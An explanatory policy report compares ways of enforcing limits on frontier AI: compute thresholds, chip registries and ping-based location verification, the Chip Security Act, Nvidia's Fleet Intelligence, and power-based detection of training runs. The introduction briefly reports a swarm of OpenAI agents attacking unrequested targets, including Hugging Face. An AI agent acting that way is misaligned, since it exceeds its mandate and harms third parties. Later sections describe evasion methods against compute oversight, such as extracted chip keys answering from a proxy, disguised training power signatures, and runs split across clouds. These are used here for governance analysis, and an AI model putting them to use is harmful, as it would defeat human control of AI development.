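# Enforcing limits on frontier AI: chip tracking, data-centre location and compulsory insurance compared with arms-control treaties

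## What would be limited, and how a limit is enforced

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on how states might check one another's claims about AI, applies the term to models that do many tasks as well as today's most advanced ones or better, so a model at the frontier this year may well be behind it next year. Governments that wanted to limit this work could track the specialised chips that do the computing and meter their use, decide where data centres may be located and who may run them, make developers pay for the harm they cause and insure against it, or agree limits by treaty and inspect one another.

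Proposals to pause AI development go back to 2023, but the question became pressing in 2026, when the heads of leading developers took it up. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called for companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also asked the industry to slow down. Two days later President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump treats AI as a contest with China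 and wants minimal regulation, and Congress is too divided to act.

### Training, running and the FLOP

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a model is made and used. Developers first design the network, then train it by having it process vast amounts of data, much of it from the internet, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. They then enhance the trained model, for instance by having people rate its answers. Once they deploy it, the model answers requests, a process called inference.

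Training a model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen. But popular models serve so many people that running them uses most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon's cloud division once put the share at 90 percent of its workload. A rule about training therefore covers a small number of very large events, while a rule about running models has to cover continuous activity around the world.

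Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total for a training run depends on the size of the network, the amount of data and how often the network goes over it. This total is a convenient measure for a rule because it stays the same whether the developer uses many chips briefly or fewer chips for longer. A 2023 US executive order set the reporting threshold for developers at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A cluster that performs 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second would reach that total in a million seconds, a little under twelve days, at full speed. A cluster a tenth of the size would need nearly four months.

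Developers keep buying more compute because more compute has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's basic prediction error falls along a regular curve as the network, the data and the compute grow. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chip performance for the same price doubled only every two to two and a half years, which accounts for less than a hundredfold of that growth. Most of the rest came from spending on ever larger clusters.

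FLOP is a rough measure of danger. Scaling laws predict average error well but particular skills badly, and a skill can appear quite suddenly. Total training FLOP also leaves out any gains a developer gets later by letting the model reason longer before it answers.

### Kinds of limit

The simplest proposal is to cap the compute used in any training run at a fixed number of FLOP. Developers and inspectors can both calculate how much compute a run will use before it starts, and some draft treaties rely on such a cap. Sastry and colleagues describe a physical version that restricts connections between chips so that customers cannot join too many of them into one machine. But because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, a fixed cap allows stronger models each year.

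*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) goes further, arguing for a global moratorium on building and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophe. Barnett and Scher accept that this could take decades. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks the present course will probably end in catastrophe. They distinguish this Halt from an Off Switch, their term for the monitoring, legal powers and institutions that would let the world stop if it decided to, which a government could support without supporting a Halt.

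Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then push hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, work would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. They disagree largely about how long safety research needs. In September Amodei thought that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small takes many years, far longer than the American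 lead over China. If he is right, a purely domestic slowdown would not last long enough.

Some limits are conditions that a developer must meet before work may continue. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks it would be reasonable to ban developers from proceeding with AI that could kill everyone unless a neutral third party certifies that they meet clear safety standards. He compares this with the safety cases that governments already require for nuclear power and commercial flight. The proposals for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November are mostly conditions too. Regulators could block the training or use of a model that had passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Amodei prefers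 such thresholds to caps on compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*, and leaves their values to an expert agency.

OpenAI published a proposal the same day. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it would let developers pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, with the thresholds based on perplexity (a score of how well a model predicts text) and other tests. The proposal is still far from an enforceable rule. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI does not say where the first threshold would lie, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories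 and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Some politicians would ban certain capabilities, whatever the safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. Casar describes the target as AI too powerful for humans to control. OpenAI's proposal includes a less strict limit, a ceiling on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

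Bans and capability thresholds directly restrict what people worry about, while a FLOP cap restricts a proxy for it. But an authority can test a model's capabilities only during or after training, when the developer may already have dangerous weights. To address this, the authority could use a FLOP threshold to choose which training runs to examine, and capability tests to decide which of those may continue.

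### Four steps of enforcement

None of these limits binds anyone until four things have happened:

1. An authority sets the limit in terms that somebody can check.
2. It detects a breach.
3. It establishes who is responsible.
4. It compels them to stop or to pay.

Responsibility can be hard to assign because most AI development takes place on rented chips. A cloud company may own the machines while a customer in another country does the training. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report very large computing jobs. A regulator could then trace a dangerous system to whoever deployed it and have the cloud company shut it down.

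The instruments serve different steps of enforcement. Chip tracking helps with detection, and also with compulsion if the chips have a function that restricts their use. Rules on data centres help with detection and responsibility, and give the host country a company within its borders that it can order to cut off a customer. Liability law sets no FLOP limit, but establishes who is responsible and makes that party pay. Compulsory insurance secures that payment and bars developers without cover from starting. A treaty sets the limit between states and arranges for detection, but leaves most of the compulsion to national governments.

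Detection matters even where nobody can punish violations. Carlsmith supposes that two rival countries could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if the first country builds it alone, 60 percent if the rival gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the first country does better to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so the first country may well prefer to hold back. Restraint can then last without penalties, provided each side can see what the other is doing. OpenAI complained in November that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. Carlsmith says the example breaks down when one side does not believe in the danger.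 That side will rush whatever it sees, and only compulsion would stop it.

Most of the instruments act before any harm occurs, but liability applies afterwards and deters developers only because they expect to have to pay. For most products that is enough, or nearly enough. Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating how people use finished models is not enough for the most severe AI risks, partly because copies need so little compute that regulators would struggle to find them all, and partly because thieves can steal a model and run it out of the law's reach. A model used in one small laboratory might also help to design a pathogen that spreads everywhere. Liability also works less well when the damage exceeds everything the developer owns, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem.

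Rules that apply in advance also restrict work that would have harmed nobody. Sastry and colleagues accept this and recommend controls on compute only for risks that justify intervening beforehand. A government can combine advance rules with liability. Under Amodei's proposal, according to Diario TI, safety rules would not exempt companies from civil liability.

### Why compute is the favoured point of control

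Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. In 2018 Tim Hwang drew attention to the role of compute in governing AI, and in 2024 Sastry and colleagues set out the idea most fully. They argue that compute matters a great deal to the result and is the easiest of these inputs to see, count and withhold.

Large-scale training is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a building that can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a large power connection. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Chips are also physical objects, so whoever holds one can unplug it, and only one customer can use it at a time. An inspector can count chips and read their speed from the specification, but can't measure talent this way.

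Few companies make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A government with influence over two or three of these firms can therefore affect most of the world's supply.

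Data, algorithms and trained models can't be controlled in the same way because they are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is released. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A model's weights are easier to guard while they stay on the developer's servers, but a single successful theft would allow them to be copied.

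Sastry and colleagues list many of the weak points in this case. Better algorithms and hardware will bring a given capability within reach of smaller clusters. A narrow model, in biology for example, might be dangerous after a training run far below any sensible threshold. Developers may learn to spread training over many sites. Chip controls also give a rival country a reason to build its own supply. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction. If the controls work, whoever runs them gains a good deal of power and sees a good deal of private information. The paper by Sastry and colleagues had nineteen authors, from OpenAI, research institutes and universities, who disagreed about which of its mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

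Most large data centres hold general-purpose computers. A satellite image can show the building, but not whether the computers inside are training a frontier model, answering chatbot users or doing work unrelated to AI.

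## Tracking where AI chips are

An authority that wants to know who could train a frontier model can start by finding out who holds the chips. So far, governments have pursued chip tracking mainly to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have got round the restrictions. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has no reliable way of knowing where a chip ends up after its first export. A government enforcing a limit on AI development would need the same information for chips at home as well as abroad.

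### From factory to server

TSMC makes and packages most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. A chip may then go through several rounds of testing, and sometimes be shipped more than once, before it reaches a data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Along the way, a company such as Dell or Supermicro builds it into a server, and a distributor may sell that server to the company that will run it.

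A chip registry would be a central record of every chip, its holder and its address. It could work like this:

| Step | What the registry would record |
|---|---|
| The factory finishes the chip | Model, serial number and the public key that identifies the chip |
| A testing company receives it | Company, address, dates of arrival and departure, any chips that failed |
| A server maker installs it | Serial number of the server and of every chip inside |
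| A distributor or cloud company buys the server | Seller, buyer, date, export licence and intended address |
| The data centre switches it on | Actual address and the result of the first location check |
| The owner sells or scraps it | New owner and address, or proof of destruction |

One named company would have to account for the chip at every point, but the registry would depend on that company telling the truth. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the usual smuggling method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The registry would still list the chips at the shell company's address.

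Someone therefore has to check the entries. The numbers do not appear to match for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports collected in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has counted all the processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

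Smugglers have also fooled inspectors. In written testimony to a House committee in 2025, Gregory Allen cited an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. A secret key inside the chip is much harder to copy than a label, so most proposals for checking chips remotely rely on one.

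US authorities have also used a cruder method, hiding tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, as Reuters reported and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. This can catch a particular smuggler, but it doesn't track any other shipments.

### How a ping limits the distance

Recent Nvidia chips can prove their identity cryptographically. Each holds a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that a signature came from that chip. Ping-based location verification combines this ability with the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

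1. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark notes how long the reply took and checks the signature against the public key on record.
4. It multiplies the time by the speed of the signal and halves the result, because the signal had to travel both ways.

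If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than *vt*/2. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies in 1 ms is within 150 km of the landmark, whatever equipment the smuggler has. Light in glass fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 100 km. This lower limit assumes fibre all the way, and a microwave link through the air would be faster.

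A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up beyond these limits. Suppose a chip is registered as being in Kuala Lumpur, where there is a landmark, but is really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. Its reply would take at least 17 ms, or 25 ms over fibre, so a reply within 5 ms would rule out Shenzhen. A 40 ms reply would be inconclusive, since the chip might be in China or on a slow connection in Kuala Lumpur.

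One landmark only places the chip somewhere inside a circle. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. For example, if two landmarks are 300 km apart, and replies over fibre put the chip within 200 km of the first and 150 km of the second, the overlap is a lens-shaped area 50 km across at its widest and about 180 km from tip to tip. A third landmark off to one side would shrink the area further.

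Network delay widens the area again. Data rarely travels in a straight line, and each router adds a small delay. If both replies in the example took 1 ms longer, the radius of each circle would grow by 100 km, and the overlap would be 250 km across and about 450 km long. Landmarks can reduce this error by sending many pings and using the fastest reply. Signing also takes time. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a memo informed by interviews with seven professors, describes a version in which the chip first proves its identity and opens an encrypted connection, and the landmarks then time the round trip over that connection. The memo cites a 2022 study by Katharina Kohls and colleagues in which the median error was below 100 km. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

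Satellite navigation is more precise than timing, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that timing is harder to fake and precise enough for export controls. An error of 100 km hardly matters for telling whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it would matter for a data centre in northern Vietnam, close to the Chinese border.

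The weakest point is probably the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. A smuggler could then load the key into a cheap device in Kuala Lumpur that answers on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, and the timing of the replies would look correct. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method identified up to 100 percent of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

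Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that pings also provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Smugglers usually divert chips at these stages. The first warning might come only when a chip fails to appear online at its destination, and by then it could already be in China.

### What CSET concluded

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared tracking methods in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Pings and physical inspections did best. Inventory software, video inspections, mail-in inspections and other kinds of geolocation were all less robust than pings.

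They would combine the two leading methods, using a central ping system to find suspicious cases and inspectors to investigate them. Inspections become expensive as the number of chips grows, while one landmark server can check many chips. In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET found pings more cost-effective and recommended only small numbers of inspections.

CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports higher IAPS figures of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used servers that Google already rents out, so a real system might not need many new ones. Even the highest of these figures is tiny compared with the price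 of the chips, but none includes the cost of the investigators who would have to follow up the results.

According to the CSET paper, the system should produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also has significant shortcomings that limit its net value and have received too little attention. Leads are of little use unless someone pursues them, and Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

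CSET also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, checking its location and reporting any discrepancy. This could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. A server may be resold several times, and if each seller passed this responsibility to the buyer, it could end up with the shell company itself. CSET proposes that a separate operator, certified by BIS, run the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports. If Nvidia ran them, it would have to police the customers it depends on for revenue.

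CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first. After a trial period, BIS could either require the methods that worked or keep letting companies choose.

### How many chips smugglers divert

Court cases, customs records and online advertisements suggest that AI chips have been diverted, although Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The scale of the diversion is very uncertain.

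The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. They multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each to estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended this work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

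Epoch AI, which collects data on AI development, estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate channels, discounted the total for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It then estimated sales inside China with a method based on CNAS's, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

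The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that a quarter is detected, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It based this figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to chip smuggling. Two cases, Megaspeed and a group of Supermicro employees, account for about 90 percent of the alleged diversion in its database, and neither rests on a conviction. Prosecutors say the Supermicro group sent $2.5 billion of chips to a front company, but state explicitly only that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

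Trade records offer a separate check on where chips go. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large and involves a known smuggling route. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, traced $13.4 million of chips moving through Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, but counted only shipments whose records explicitly mentioned the chips.

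Even the low estimates of chip smuggling matter for a limit on training. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so around 29,000 of them could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. The bottom of Epoch AI's range is ten times that number. But many of the smuggled chips went to small buyers and would be useless for such a run unless someone gathered them in one place or linked them over a network.

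### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the Act would require advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location verification.

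The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the chairman's allies on the House's China committee pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that they say used restricted Nvidia chips, and to new charges against three people over billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips.

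The committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, and the options include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would be enough, so the Act could become law without any chip ever responding to a ping. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the text at length, though Rehman has no legal experience. It objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. Smugglers who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, and the copied serial numbers in Allen's testimony suggest that this concern is justified.

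Rehman also shows that the deadlines slipped. Commerce would have a year, up from 180 days, to require a first mechanism and to set up reporting of suspected diversion and tampering. It would have two years, up from one, to study stronger mechanisms. It could then take another two years to require them, but would no longer have to, because "shall" has become "may". If the President signed this version in December 2026, the first requirement could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones, if Commerce chose to impose them, as late as the end of 2030. The committee's text would also allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. That record would be the nearest thing in the bill to a registry, but it would leave out chips that stay in the United States.

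Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, while the Senate's version stalled, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final package. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day that the Act had changed little and would require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, which Congress still had to pass and the President still had to sign.

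A separate Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. An informant inside a shell company might expose smuggling that location pings would miss, such as the diversion of chips before they are switched on.

### The dispute over feasibility and kill switches

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have taken a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that the company's representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia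 did not respond to requests for comment. But the H100 demonstration had already shown that the basic technique works.

Some critics doubt that tracking chips would work at scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that chips often sit in layered and opaque infrastructure, and that tracking them would take vast resources and international cooperation that does not exist. Another complaint was that the deadline was too short, because a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, replied that the necessary key is already in Nvidia's processors. If so, a firmware update would be enough, which IAPS thought might take as little as six months.

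Supporters have a fairly strong answer to privacy concerns. A ping gives a chip's approximate location and reveals none of the data it is processing. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, adds that companies would do the verifying, not the government. Sites without an internet connection could use audits. Foreign buyers may still object to an American system that monitors their equipment. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Critics fear that such suspicions will drive customers to Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite, because a government could approve more exports if it could verify where chips were.

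The most heated argument is about kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia promises "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund says the Act explicitly forbids such mechanisms, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that would hinder the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause would prevent Commerce from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it would not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

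*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes location verification, which reports where a chip is, from offline licensing, under which a chip would need permission to keep working. But critics' suspicion that location verification may lead to licensing has some basis. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and verification of that licence before the chip could connect.

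### Nvidia's own system

While the industry fought the bill, Nvidia built something similar. It announced the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data about the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program can only read this data, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). For the two newest generations of chip, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. An Nvidia official told reporters that the company could estimate a chip's position from communication delays with its own servers. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can't disable a chip, and thought it would do little against smuggling while operators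 could decline to install it.

Nvidia has since made the system harder to decline. It first required Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November 2026, the day before Congress began questioning its executives about the diversion of chips to China, it extended the requirement to all companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power, known as neoclouds. They will have to use the system to show BIS where their chips are, and Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery.

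The announcement undermines the claim that tracking is infeasible, but Nvidia has given no timetable and has not said exactly how it will verify locations. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it has also disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them are new and powerful, they are at most a few percent of the world's total, which Epoch AI's figures imply was about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia also runs the service itself, which creates the conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid.

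### What a location leaves out

A chip can be at its registered location and still serve a customer whom the law was meant to exclude. For example, a Chinese company can rent processors in Malaysia over the internet without importing anything. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate because US rules generally allowed them at the time. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now restricts some of this remote access. To enforce it, officials must know who the customer is, and they can't learn that from a location ping.

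Enforcing a limit on training requires more than location data, because neither a chip's location nor a satellite image of a data centre shows what the chips are computing. Fleet Intelligence records how heavily each chip is used and how much data passes between chips, which might indicate the kind of job. Proving that a data centre had trained a model above a compute threshold would require metering or workload verification.

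## Measuring what AI chips are used for

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An inspector can count chips and days and measure power in megawatts but can't see FLOP, so the authority has to convert between these measurements and FLOP.

A chip like the H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak. In a large training run it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume it averages 40 percent of that speed. The conversion then goes like this:

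1. Each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second.
2. The run needs 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.
3. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips.
4. At an assumed 1.4 kW a chip, including the rest of the server and some cooling, they draw roughly 45 MW.

These figures rise with the threshold. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW for the same 90 days. Treaty proposals that include a ban set the threshold between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). At the bottom of that range, a developer would need only 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, which would be far easier to hide.

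Counting chips gives only an upper limit on how much computation a developer has done. Running at peak speed for 90 days, 32,000 chips would perform 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer would reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> if the chips averaged 40 percent of peak, but would get only halfway there at 20 percent.

A second estimate comes from the model's design. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the chips could have done much more work than the declared design required, either the training run was inefficient or the chips were also used for something else.

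### Thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order with the 10<sup>26</sup> reporting threshold in January 2025, but states have since adopted the same number. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies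 the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold to large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Crossing any of these thresholds creates duties, but doesn't oblige a developer to stop. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms that could help, on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The main options, roughly from the least intrusive to the most, are:

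| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the authority must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | The developer's own calculation | A declared FLOP total | The developer | In use |
| Cloud records | Chip-hours, chip types, network layout | An upper limit for each customer | The cloud company | In use for billing |
| Power and network measurements | Electrical readings, data traffic | Signs of undeclared work | The sensors and the security of the site | Basic power metering in use, the rest in tests or on paper |
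| On-chip metering | Operations counted inside the chip | A signed FLOP total | The chip's designer, manufacturer and secret key | Five and a half to eight years from wide use |
| Recomputing samples | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Whether the declared work checks out | The computers that repeat the work | Research |
| Limits on linking chips | A list of chips that may work together | A maximum cluster size | The chips or network equipment | External limits feasible soon, on-chip limits speculative |

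### Reports and cloud records

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government before a large training run, and the cloud company checks the notification before giving them access to the chips. Cloud companies already record most of the information they would need, because they use it to bill customers and detect fraud. In a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that Ansari cites, the company would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. For a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the halfway warning would come at about 1.4 million chip-days.

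Cloud companies' records give an incomplete picture of how chips are used. A customer can divide a training run among several companies, much as money launderers divide deposits, so that each company sees only a modest job. The companies could detect this by pooling their records, but they would then have to share commercially sensitive information. When a developer uses its own data centres, no outside company has a record of the work.

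Chip-hours also don't show whether chips were used for training or inference. Software that examines power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cloud data. However, Ansari notes that nobody had systematically tested this approach against customers trying to evade it. Researchers published several such tests later in 2026.

### Power and network measurements

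In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect this cycle in the power supply of a whole data centre. Its frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. They used a sonar technique that follows a changing frequency. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

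They then tried eight ways to disguise the training. Only one worked, and in its strongest form it hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, however, the meter detected at least 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93 to 267 percent. If that held at full scale, a run that normally takes 32,000 chips would take between 62,000 and 118,000.

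These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a simulation. Other machines with a similar cycle also trigger the alarm. Even with the false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent for a day's observation, an authority monitoring 500 sites would have to investigate a false alarm every two days on average.

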